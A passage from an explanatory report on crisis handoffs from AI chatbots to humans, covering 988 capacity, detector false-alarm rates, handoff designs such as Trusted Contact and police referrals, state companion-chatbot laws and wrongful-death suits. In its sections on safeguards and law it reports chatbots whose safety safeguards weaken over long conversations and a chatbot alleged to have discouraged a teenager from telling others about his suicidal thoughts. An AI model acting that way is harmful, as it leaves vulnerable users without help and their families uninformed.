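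A crisis line therefore has to weigh people who would die without a forced visit against people who never call because such visits happen, and neither number is known. The case for sending help is strongest when a person has a plan, can carry it out and won't agree to anything safer. It is much weaker when the counsellor has only a vague statement or a dropped call to go on. Telling callers early on what could lead to a visit would respect them more than letting them find out when it happens, though it might make some say less.

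### Whether somebody answers

A referral to 988 also depends on a counsellor being free. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats to the Lifeline from July 2022 to September 2025. Over that period, monthly calls rose by about 87%, chats by 23% and texts by about 260%, from 33,279 to 119,747. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the line, counted more than 8 million contacts in 2025 (SAMHSA, 2026).

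Callers' average wait stayed between 31 and 39 seconds throughout the period. The network sends each call to a centre near the caller's approximate location and passes it to a national backup centre if nobody answers within two minutes. By September 2025, counsellors answered about 90% of calls, with state rates ranging from about 57% to 100%.

Texting is less reliable than calling. The average wait for a reply ranged from 44 seconds in the best month to more than 12 minutes in the worst. Text conversations occupy counsellors for longer than calls do, and some states don't staff their text service around the clock. A text moves to a backup centre after five minutes. Backup centres answered 58% of texts over the whole period, and their counsellors know less about services where the person lives.

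The network also routes texts by the phone's area code, so a student with an Ohio number who texts from a college in Oregon will reach a counsellor who knows about clinics in Ohio. The large phone companies must start sending the approximate location of texts by April 2027. The backup centres work only in English, so people who want help in Spanish must wait until a Spanish-speaking counsellor is free.

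This matters for chatbots because their users are already typing and may well prefer to text. Twelve minutes is a long wait for someone who has just been confiding in a program that replies within seconds. In some months nearly one text in five went unanswered, though GAO's figures don't show how many texters gave up during the longest waits.

Staffing limits how much faster the service can get. About three in four call centres reported staff shortages in a 2025 survey that KFF cites, and state officials told GAO that the work is stressful, poorly paid and hard to recruit for. Services can also lose their funding. The Lifeline's specialist service for young LGBTQ+ people took 69,571 contacts in June 2025, about a tenth of the total, and the government closed it the next month. By October 2026 the health department was restoring it under pressure from Congress, according to KFF's *As HHS Restores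 the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line* (2026).

Chatbots could greatly increase the load on 988. OpenAI's figures imply that about 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a fifth of them are in the United States and one in ten of those took the chatbot's advice and texted 988, the line would get about 117,000 more texts a month. That would roughly double the number counsellors received in September 2025.

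## Handoff designs for chatbots, judged by the reform evidence

A man who lives with his father tells a chatbot that he does not want to be here tomorrow. Depending on how the company has designed its product, the chatbot might reply kindly, give him a phone number or connect him to a live counsellor, or the company might alert his father or the police. These responses differ mainly in how much he has to do himself and in who else finds out.

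AI companies have mostly worked out their responses separately. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), prepared for a March 2026 workshop at OpenAI's New York offices, compared what six companies had published by February. Five had public rules on self-harm, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had none. Most gave users crisis resources but disagreed about what else a chatbot should do. ChatGPT might offer a "grounding" exercise, which calms people by turning their attention to their surroundings. Google's policy for Gemini was to show crisis resources and not continue the conversation. Partnership on AI, the non-profit that ran the workshop, groups companies' responses into six common types. The table below includes similar designs but orders them by how far they reach beyond the chat.

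| Design | What happens | Who else learns of the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Better reply | The chatbot asks about danger, calms the user and helps them plan | Nobody |
| Hotline number | The chatbot gives a number and the user calls it | A counsellor, if the user calls |
| One-click helpline | The chatbot shows a local service that the user can open directly | A counsellor, if the user clicks |
| Live transfer | The chatbot connects the user to a counsellor and passes on a summary | A counsellor, if the user agrees |
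| Notice to a chosen person | Company staff review the chat and alert someone the user has named | The reviewers and a friend or relative |
| Report to police | Company staff review the chat and contact the authorities | The reviewers and the police |

### How often a detector would be wrong

All of these designs depend on noticing the crisis. OpenAI has not published error rates for its detector, so suppose that it catches 90% of people in crisis and correctly passes over 99% of everybody else. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% of them in crisis, a week would look like this:

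- People in crisis: 800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million
- Correct flags: 1.2 million × 0.90 = 1.08 million
- False flags: 798.8 million × 0.01 = about 8 million
- Share of flags that are correct: 1.08 ÷ (1.08 + 7.99) = about 12%

Nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong, because there are more than 600 users who are not in crisis for every one who is. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand would raise about 800,000 false alarms a week. These rates are illustrative.

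The harm a false alarm does depends on the handoff design. A student who asks about *Romeo and Juliet* and sees a helpline number loses nothing. An alert to the student's mother would upset the family, and a police visit could get somebody hurt. A company can therefore use a loose detector to offer a phone number but needs a much stricter one before it contacts anybody else.

Human reviewers can weed out false alarms only if there are few enough flags to read. If each of the 9 million weekly flags took five minutes, reviewing them would occupy about 19,000 people full time. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so they can see only a small fraction of the conversations a detector like this would flag. To reduce the flags to a number a small team can read, a company has to set its threshold high, and it will then miss many people in danger.

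Even when a chatbot correctly flags someone as being at high risk of suicide, nobody can tell whether that person will die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

### A better reply

The least intrusive design keeps the man in the chat and improves the replies he gets. The chatbot asks whether he is thinking of suicide and how close he is to acting, then responds in proportion to the risk his answers suggest. It might then help him write a safety plan, which Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish from just telling someone to call 988. Kaveladze and colleagues also want it to suggest support that fits the person's problem, such as a local peer group, video counselling or help with housing.

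Companies differ in how much of this they attempt, and some chatbots have offered little beyond a crisis number. OpenAI has begun to give ChatGPT "safety summaries", notes on earlier signs of danger that it can consider when replying. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, and the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. These figures come from graded replies, so they don't show whether any user was safer. An inaccurate summary could also mislead the chatbot about a user's history.

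The closest police reform is Crisis Intervention Teams, which keep the same responder and try to improve their skills, but the training had little measurable effect on arrests. A chatbot may be easier to improve than an officer, since a protocol written by clinicians sharply reduced faulty replies in laboratory tests. But the best results for safety plans came from hospitals whose staff also phoned patients after they went home. A chatbot that waits for the user to write again can offer only the plan. It also leaves everyone else unaware, as Sophie Rottenberg's parents were.

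### A number, or a helpline one click away

The most common handoff is giving the user a crisis line number. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to 988 in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain and to the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Other companies do this less consistently. Saltz and Leibowicz cite reports that Grok gave crisis resources only some of the time, and Meta let developers using its Llama models decide whether to add such safeguards.

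Showing a helpline number is easy and doesn't expose the user to anyone, so it's a sensible minimum even if the crisis detector is usually wrong. But it leaves most of the work to the person in crisis, who is least able to do it. OpenAI says Adam Raine received more than 100 referrals, and none of the people who described their crises to Ajmani and colleagues had called a helpline afterwards.

OpenAI now tries to make the call easier with help from ThroughLine, a company that keeps a checked directory of more than 1,500 services in over 170 countries and also sells access to other platforms. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, when the company's systems detect possible distress, a short message such as "Help is available" appears with services for the user's location. The user can click on one to talk to an independent organisation by phone, text or chat. OpenAI doesn't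 pass on any of the conversation, and the counsellor can't see the user's account.

A local directory gives users outside the United States a number that works where they live. ThroughLine's directory also covers sexual assault, eating disorders and other crises that most chatbot tests leave out. It is less likely to help someone who has just lost their home, because OpenAI warns its users that crisis lines are not designed for housing problems.

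The case for the button comes mainly from the Dutch trial, in which about a third of the volunteers chose the helpline when the only other button was "exit". Because a chatbot user can also keep typing, the button will probably do much worse than it did in the trial, though still better than a printed number.

Privacy also has a drawback here. If the man clicks, he'll have to explain himself again, this time to a stranger. For someone who opened a chatbot to avoid that, the second telling may be harder than the first.

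### Live transfer to a counsellor

A live transfer would spare him that. In the design Police1 describes, the chatbot recognises the danger and offers to connect him with a crisis counsellor by phone or text. If he accepts, the counsellor receives a short summary of the conversation and any contact details he has agreed to share. The counsellor then decides whether to talk him through the night, send a mobile crisis team or call 911. If the counsellor calls 911, the dispatcher speaks to a trained person who can answer questions.

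The Jed Foundation, a youth mental health charity, asks in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* for warm handoffs of this kind to Crisis Text Line or 988. But as of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected users in a self-harm crisis to direct human support. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, and warned that this would take time.

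Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety. In that research, however, one human helper introduced the patient to another, and nobody knows whether an introduction by a chatbot feels as warm.

A transfer also brings the user into a system that can send police without the user's agreement. Someone who confided in a chatbot because it couldn't send police should be told this before accepting the transfer. The chatbot should stay in the conversation until the counsellor has taken over, and someone has to be responsible if the user then goes silent, as Anthony Zoroya did.

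#### Whether counsellors could take the extra people

If one in ten of the 1.2 million accepted a transfer, counsellors would receive 120,000 more people a week. ChatGPT's users live all over the world, so the transfers would be spread over many countries' services. If a fifth went to the 988 Lifeline, which handles about 154,000 contacts a week, it would get 24,000 more, an increase of about a sixth. It could handle them only with more staff, and many centres are already short of staff.

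If the detector's 8 million false alarms led to the same offer and only one in a hundred of those users accepted it, another 80,000 people a week would join the queue. Some would be lonely or upset and would benefit from talking to someone, but they'd wait in the same line as people in immediate danger.

Waiting times also rise much faster than demand when a service is nearly full. A centre with ten counsellors and conversations averaging half an hour could handle at most 20 conversations an hour. If 16 people an hour called at random times, they would wait about 6 minutes on average, by the standard queueing formula. At 18 an hour, 12.5% more, they would wait about 20 minutes. The formula assumes that nobody gives up, but some real callers do, and those in most danger may be among them.

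*When AI Listens First* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning in a mathematical model of a helpline whose callers talk to an AI system that can escalate them to a human counsellor. The AI both judges risk and offers emotional support, while callers wait and sometimes hang up. In the model, a more accurate or more comforting AI doesn't always lead to better outcomes. This could happen if better detection sends more callers to the counsellors, which lengthens the wait and leads more people to hang up. Under fairly mild assumptions, the model's best strategy is to put all the effort into either judging risk or giving support, depending on which works better and how much each helps the other.

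The model is deliberately simple, so it can't predict what would happen at 988. A general-purpose chatbot could also keep a user company during the wait, which might reduce the number who give up. But the result is a good reason for companies to judge a transfer feature by how many people reach a counsellor and how long they wait, rather than by how many it sends on. *Mental Health Support Hotlines as Capacity-Limited Services* (2026) analyses an example of the data required, the full record of attempted calls to China's national hotline, 12356, including those in which nobody assessed the caller.

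Letting users choose might ease the pressure. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for counsellors at a text service in India, suggests sending people who are willing to talk to an AI counsellor to an automated service, with humans available for escalation. People who want a human would go straight to one. The study leaves open whether this is feasible. The design would suit the many users who avoid helplines, but an AI would have to judge when someone who never asked for a human needs one, and weaker chatbots do worst at asking about danger.

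### A message to someone the user has chosen

Skilled police officers in San Francisco looked for a relative or neighbour who could keep an eye on a person in crisis. Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, is the closest chatbot equivalent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user names one other adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If OpenAI's automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that the company may notify the contact. It also offers ways to start a conversation with the contact.

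A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message by email, by text or in the app. It mentions that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in and links to advice on how to do so. It includes no transcript or other details of the chat.

If the man had named his father, a message might reach the father's phone at three in the morning. The father could be at his son's door in a few seconds, faster than any mobile crisis team. But if he slept through the message, he wouldn't see it until morning. OpenAI describes no check on whether the contact has seen the message or found the user safe, so follow-up is missing here too.

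Trusted Contact handles consent better than police crisis work usually does, because the user chooses the contact in advance and gets a warning before anyone sends a message. Chatterjee reports that people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside in focus groups that they wanted this kind of option, which they could set up while thinking clearly.

But few people may know the feature exists. In September 2026, Chatterjee and several other ChatGPT users at NPR and elsewhere found that the product had never told them about it. A colleague who signed up as a new user heard nothing either, and when she asked, the chatbot suggested that she might be thinking of a different app. The feature did not yet work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. It also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone typing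 about suicidal thoughts. By then the user is in crisis and has to find a contact who will accept an invitation.

Take-up limits what the feature can achieve. If one user in 20 had a trusted contact, and people in crisis were as likely as others to have one, the feature could cover 60,000 of the 1.2 million. People in crisis may be less likely to have one. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden to others, and she doubted that a chatbot could talk them past that belief. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, thought it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. That seems right, because offering it at sign-up, the way a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact, would reach people before they feel like a burden.

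The design also assumes that the person the user trusts is safe. One person who wrote to Ajmani and colleagues turned to AI because their boyfriend, who was their only support, was the problem. An abusive partner could insist on being the contact and would then receive the alerts. OpenAI lets users remove a contact at any time, but someone living with such a partner may not dare to. Trusted Contact also responds only to talk of self-harm, so a man who believes his neighbours are listening through the walls would not trigger it unless he also mentioned harming himself.

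OpenAI's parental controls, an earlier version for teenagers, can notify parents when a linked account shows signs of acute distress, without giving them access to the conversations. When the controls launched in 2025, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that alerts were expected to take hours. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* accepted that the company would sometimes raise a false alarm and argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. That is reasonable for a 14-year-old with supportive parents, but for the respondent who had not come out to family and lived in a homophobic area, an alert could lead to a conversation they had been avoiding for their own safety.

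### A report to the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Staff could refer cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The company planned an exception for minors, promising in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* to try to reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it couldn't, to contact the authorities when harm was imminent.

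A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in early 2026 raised questions about OpenAI's threshold for telling police about threats to others. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees had reviewed the flagged chats and some had recommended telling the Canadian police, but the company's leaders judged that the case did not meet the threshold. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company would refer the same account under its revised criteria, which no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September (Moon, 2026).

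The changes concern violence against others. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company notifies police of an imminent and credible risk to other people, while ChatGPT directs users in distress to helplines or, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. Some people fall into both groups. Someone in psychosis, for example, may frighten relatives and also be in danger, and a looser threshold for reporting threats will bring police to more people like this.

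OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or roughly 15 a week (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company says they disrupted violent plots. Rijo notes that it has not published how many led to arrests, how many were mistaken or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including those numbers.

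A similar policy for suicide would operate on a much larger scale. Even if reviewers caught 99 of every 100 false alarms from the detector described above, they would still send police to 80,000 people a week who were not in crisis, as well as those who were. A stricter detector would reduce that number but miss more people in crisis.

In 2017 Facebook began using software to scan posts for signs of suicidal intent, and its reviewers could ask local emergency services to visit the person. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide in a year. So a technology company can arrange such visits, but we can't tell from this figure how many of those people were in danger or whether the visits helped them. People also usually wrote Facebook posts for friends to read, whereas a chatbot user may believe that nobody else is reading.

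The evidence from emergency calls and crisis lines is mostly against having chatbot companies alert emergency services about users in crisis, because fear of the police already deters some people from seeking help. Civilian teams would be a better choice than officers, but a company's alert might still bring the police. In New York, for example, the police handle calls that nobody can assess, and a chatbot company's reviewer would know only what the user had typed.

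Police1 suggests two ways to make contact with emergency services less dangerous. Users could set up a "safety profile" in advance, with a verified phone number, a home address and emergency contacts, and the chatbot would ask before using it. Chatbots could also send alerts to 911 centres as data in a standard format, and supervisors would decide which to treat as emergency calls. The safety profile is the stronger proposal because it gives dispatchers an address and lets the user decide whether to share it. The data feed wouldn't make the alerts more accurate, and centres that already struggle to answer calls would have to sort through them.

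The decision is still difficult when a user has a plan, is about to act and refuses every offer, because a company that knows where they are may be the only one who could send help. If companies never did so, some people would die who could have been saved. Crisis lines face the same choice, but their counsellors can ask another question before deciding, which a reviewer reading a transcript an hour later cannot do.

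### When the user wants to keep talking

A person who opened a chatbot to avoid talking to a stranger may see a handoff as the end of the conversation they wanted. Partnership on AI lists this among the unsolved problems. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation in a crisis can be harmful because it amounts to abandoning the user. The reluctant Koko users, many of whom just wanted to chat, give this objection some support.

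Yet most of the people whom Ajmani and colleagues surveyed wanted as much help as possible, including referrals to outside resources, according to Kaveladze and colleagues, several of whom worked on that survey. So people can want to know about other help and still not use it that night. A referral offered alongside the conversation would suit them better than one that replaces it.

Of the six designs, only a hotline message that shuts down the chat requires the conversation to end. A helpline button can appear beside the conversation, and Trusted Contact lets the user keep typing while the reviewers read. The chat can also continue during a phone call. Police1 describes a hypothetical chatbot that stays on the screen during a 911 call, prompts the user to confirm the address, and explains what the dispatcher will ask. Kaveladze and colleagues would also keep the chatbot supportive before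 and during a referral, and would have it recommend emergency care even when the user objects.

Keeping the conversation open has its own risks. OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over many messages. Users who find the chat good enough may also see no reason to tell a person, which Laura Reiley believes happened with her daughter.

A company could find out which risk is greater by showing every user in crisis the same helpline button and randomly varying what the chatbot does next. The chatbot would continue supporting half of them as before, and with the rest it would stay just as warm but steer the conversation towards whom they could tell and what they might say. The useful outcome would be whether users had spoken to another person by the next day, which Koko's trial measured by asking them.

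## Who should be responsible when a chatbot is the first contact

If the man who lives with his father tells a chatbot at two in the morning that he doesn't want to be here tomorrow, somebody has to decide whether to do more than reply. If he dies, his father may want somebody held responsible. If he accepts a transfer to a counsellor, somebody must already have paid for the counsellor. The law can divide these responsibilities, though people often discuss them as if one party had to take on all of them. A statute could oblige the company to act, a court could decide who is liable for a death, and taxes could pay for the counsellor.

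### Police, pastors, therapists and rescuers

American police generally have no constitutional duty to protect any particular person. *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) concerned a four-year-old boy whose father had beaten him until he suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had recorded signs of abuse for months but left him at home. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution limits what the state does to people but doesn't usually require it to protect them from one another, unless it has taken them into custody. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), a Colorado woman had repeatedly asked the police to find her three daughters, whom her estranged husband had taken in violation of a restraining order. The police did little, and he killed the girls. The Court ruled that she had no constitutional right to have the order enforced.

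These rulings don't apply to chatbot companies, because the Constitution binds governments. But they show that police became the default responder even though they owed most callers no duty that a federal court would enforce. Officers came because their departments and the public expected it. European law is stricter. Since *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), police who know of a real and immediate risk to someone's life must take reasonable steps to prevent it. This is partly why English forces still respond to the most serious calls under Right Care, Right Person.

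Therapists can have a legal duty to people they have never met. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him briefly, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person if they know, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to that person. Many other states have adopted some version of the rule.

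Victims of violence are now trying to hold chatbot companies to something similar. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports on a woman who feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account, and in April 2026 a San Francisco judge kept it blocked and ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs. The emergency order didn't settle whether OpenAI had a duty to protect her. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

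The Tarasoff rule fits suicide poorly. In *Bellah v. Greenspoon* (1978), a California appeals court refused to make a psychiatrist liable for not warning a suicidal patient's parents, because it gave confidentiality more weight when the patient endangered only herself. A therapist can still be liable for treating such a patient carelessly. But Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians accept an enforceable duty of care when they take on that work, and AI systems don't. A lawsuit described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* tries to get around the lack of such a duty by alleging that ChatGPT broke California law when it advised a man on treating his mental health problems.

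A closer precedent may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a man who died by suicide sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. It feared that such a duty would deter people from confiding in them, which is also an objection to making chatbots report their users. If courts treated a chatbot like a pastor, its maker would have no duty to give a suicidal user even a hotline number. The comparison is weak, though, because a pastor counsels a few people he knows, while a company designs one product that talks to hundreds of millions.

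The rule on rescuers fits better. In American law, a stranger normally has no duty to help someone in danger. But a person who starts helping must take reasonable care, and may be liable if carelessness makes the danger worse or if the victim relied on the help. Suppose a user names his father as a trusted contact, OpenAI's reviewers see a serious alert, and nobody notifies the father. The father could argue that he relied on OpenAI to tell him.

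This rule discourages companies from looking for signs of crisis, because a company that never looks has not started helping anyone. Companies that built detectors and contact features would take on duties that their more careless competitors avoided. Only a legal minimum that covers every company removes that advantage.

### What the chatbot laws require

American states have begun to set such a minimum. By September 2026, twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the others take effect in 2027. All twelve oblige companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. The main laws differ in what else they ask for:

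| Law | What the company must do in a crisis | What it must report | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 (in force since November 2025) | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to 988 or a similar service | Nothing about results | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 (January 2026) | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line | Number of referral notices, yearly from July 2027 | Anyone whom a violation injures |
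| Oregon, SB 1546 (January 2027) | Refer users, and intervene further if they go on expressing suicidal thoughts | Number of referrals, yearly | Individuals |
| Washington, HB 2225 (January 2027) | Refer users to a hotline or text line | Number of referrals, yearly | Individuals |
| California, Adam's Law (mostly July 2027) | For children in imminent danger, alert a linked parent or give direct access to a crisis line | Summaries of outside audits, the first due by 2029 | Public prosecutors and harmed children |
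| Illinois, AI therapy law (August 2025) | Nothing specific, but it bans therapy by AI | Nothing | State regulator |

New York's duty is the loosest. The law's text, in New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), lets companies choose their methods as long as their efforts are "reasonable". It doesn't define that word or what counts as expressing self-harm, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. A second New York law, signed in October 2026, bans twelve kinds of unsafe features for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm. It takes effect in January 2027, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

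California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), bars these chatbots from talking to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice referring users to crisis services, and the operator must publish its details. Someone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual losses, whichever is greater.

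An earlier draft of the law would have made operators report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often their chatbots raised the subject, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. It also required regular outside audits. Lawmakers replaced the audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games, and the bill lost some supporters as a result, according to a later legislative analysis. The final law still requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but it no longer requires them to publish the results.

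That matters because a count of referrals is hard to interpret on its own. It goes up if more users are in crisis, if the company uses a looser detector, or if the chatbot keeps repeating the same number to one person. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If companies also reported how many crises they detected, the public could at least see how often they act on what they notice. Oregon and Washington also require only a yearly count of referrals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). None of the three states requires companies to report whether the user reached anybody.

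Oregon's law requires companies to use clinical expertise in deciding how a chatbot responds to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, according to Tobey and colleagues. Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis. A few states require protocols to cover more than suicide, with Connecticut and Rhode Island including harm to others and Georgia and Washington including eating disorders, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Most of these protocols would still not cover a woman with a violent partner.

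### Adam's Law

California's second law, named after Adam Raine, passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat can choose to alert a parent whose account is linked, offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line such as 988, or do both. It must tell the child if it notifies the parent, and it must not notify the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm.

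OpenAI, which supported the law, already offers both a helpline button and alerts to parents, so other companies would probably have to change more to comply with this part. The exception for children at risk from their parents is sensible but hard to apply. A teenager may have told the chatbot that they haven't come out at home, but the company has no warning about a violent father the teenager never mentioned.

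If an operator learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Families such as the Raines and Sophie Rottenberg's parents had to find the conversations themselves. The law also bans operators from letting chatbots discourage a child from telling a professional or a suitable adult about a safety concern, as the Raines say ChatGPT did with their son.

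The law's default settings limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes them. These limits could prevent the long conversations in which safeguards weaken. But the law makes no exception for a child in the middle of a crisis, so companies will have to work out how to end the session without abandoning the child.

Outside auditors must check companies by 2029 and every two years after that. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called the bill too prescriptive, and a group representing start-ups had objected to its cost. The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from audits until 2032. The exemption probably covers most makers of companion chatbots, whose products did far worse in tests than most general-purpose chatbots.

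### General-purpose chatbots, therapy bans and other governments

Most people who described their crises to Ajmani and colleagues had used ChatGPT, so it matters whether a law on "companion" chatbots applies to it. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think California's definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, because it covers systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, whatever their makers intended. Other states use narrower definitions, and MultiState reports that most laws exempt systems whose main purpose isn't companionship. AI companies are lobbying over these definitions, and McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that they have tried to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

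Illinois took a different approach in August 2025, with a law that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and bars them from leaving therapeutic conversations or decisions to AI. Companies can't offer AI as therapy either, and fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The law doesn't require a crisis protocol, so it does little for someone who tells an ordinary chatbot that he wants to die. Nevada and Utah also passed laws on mental health chatbots that year.

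No general federal law covers chatbots in a crisis. In November 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked an advisory committee about mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not approved any by then. The FDA's authority depends on a product's intended use, so a company that sells a chatbot for general purposes can largely avoid it. Adam's Law uses this distinction by barring chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children unless the FDA regulates them as medical devices. The Trump administration, which has resisted much state regulation of AI, asked Congress not to override state laws that protect children from chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

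China considered the most demanding rule, in draft measures that its internet regulator published in December 2025. If a user of a humanlike chatbot explicitly mentioned suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Chatbot companies would in effect have had to run a crisis service, and with the detector described earlier, which raised 8 million false alarms a week, they would have needed an enormous staff.

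### What the courts have decided

No court has yet ruled that a chatbot company must pay for a death. The most important decision so far came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies over her son's death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She also rejected, "at least for now", the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, according to The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025).

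Judge Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. In American law, makers can be strictly liable for harm from a defective product, so the victim needn't prove carelessness. Courts have usually regarded software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. The judge treated Character.AI as a product where a claim concerned defects in the app's design, but not where it concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

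If other courts follow her ruling, families will find it easier to sue over missing safeguards than over what a chatbot said. An app with no way to alert an adult about a suicidal child has a design problem, regardless of what its chatbot says. But the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no higher court reviewed the ruling.

Two objections could still defeat many suits. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most negligence claims would fail unless a family could meet the demanding test for incitement. The second objection is that many things contribute to a suicide. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can keep them from finding that someone else's carelessness caused the death. OpenAI makes a similar argument when it points to Adam Raine's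 earlier suicidal thoughts.

Plaintiffs have responded by combining many claims. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide in 2025, brought nine claims against OpenAI, including one that it deliberately aided or encouraged his death, according to McGuireWoods (2025). State attorneys general don't face the same problem with causation, because consumer protection law generally lets a state challenge a deceptive or unfair practice without proving that it caused a particular death. Bernard and Hendrix report that many claims in the eight suits states filed in October 2026 resemble those Meta settled in August.

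OpenAI's other cases are still at an early stage. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. The judge decided only that a parallel state case was no reason to stop this one. The state case has joined about a dozen others against OpenAI, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families in a San Francisco courtroom who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

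### Would more liability make chatbots safer?

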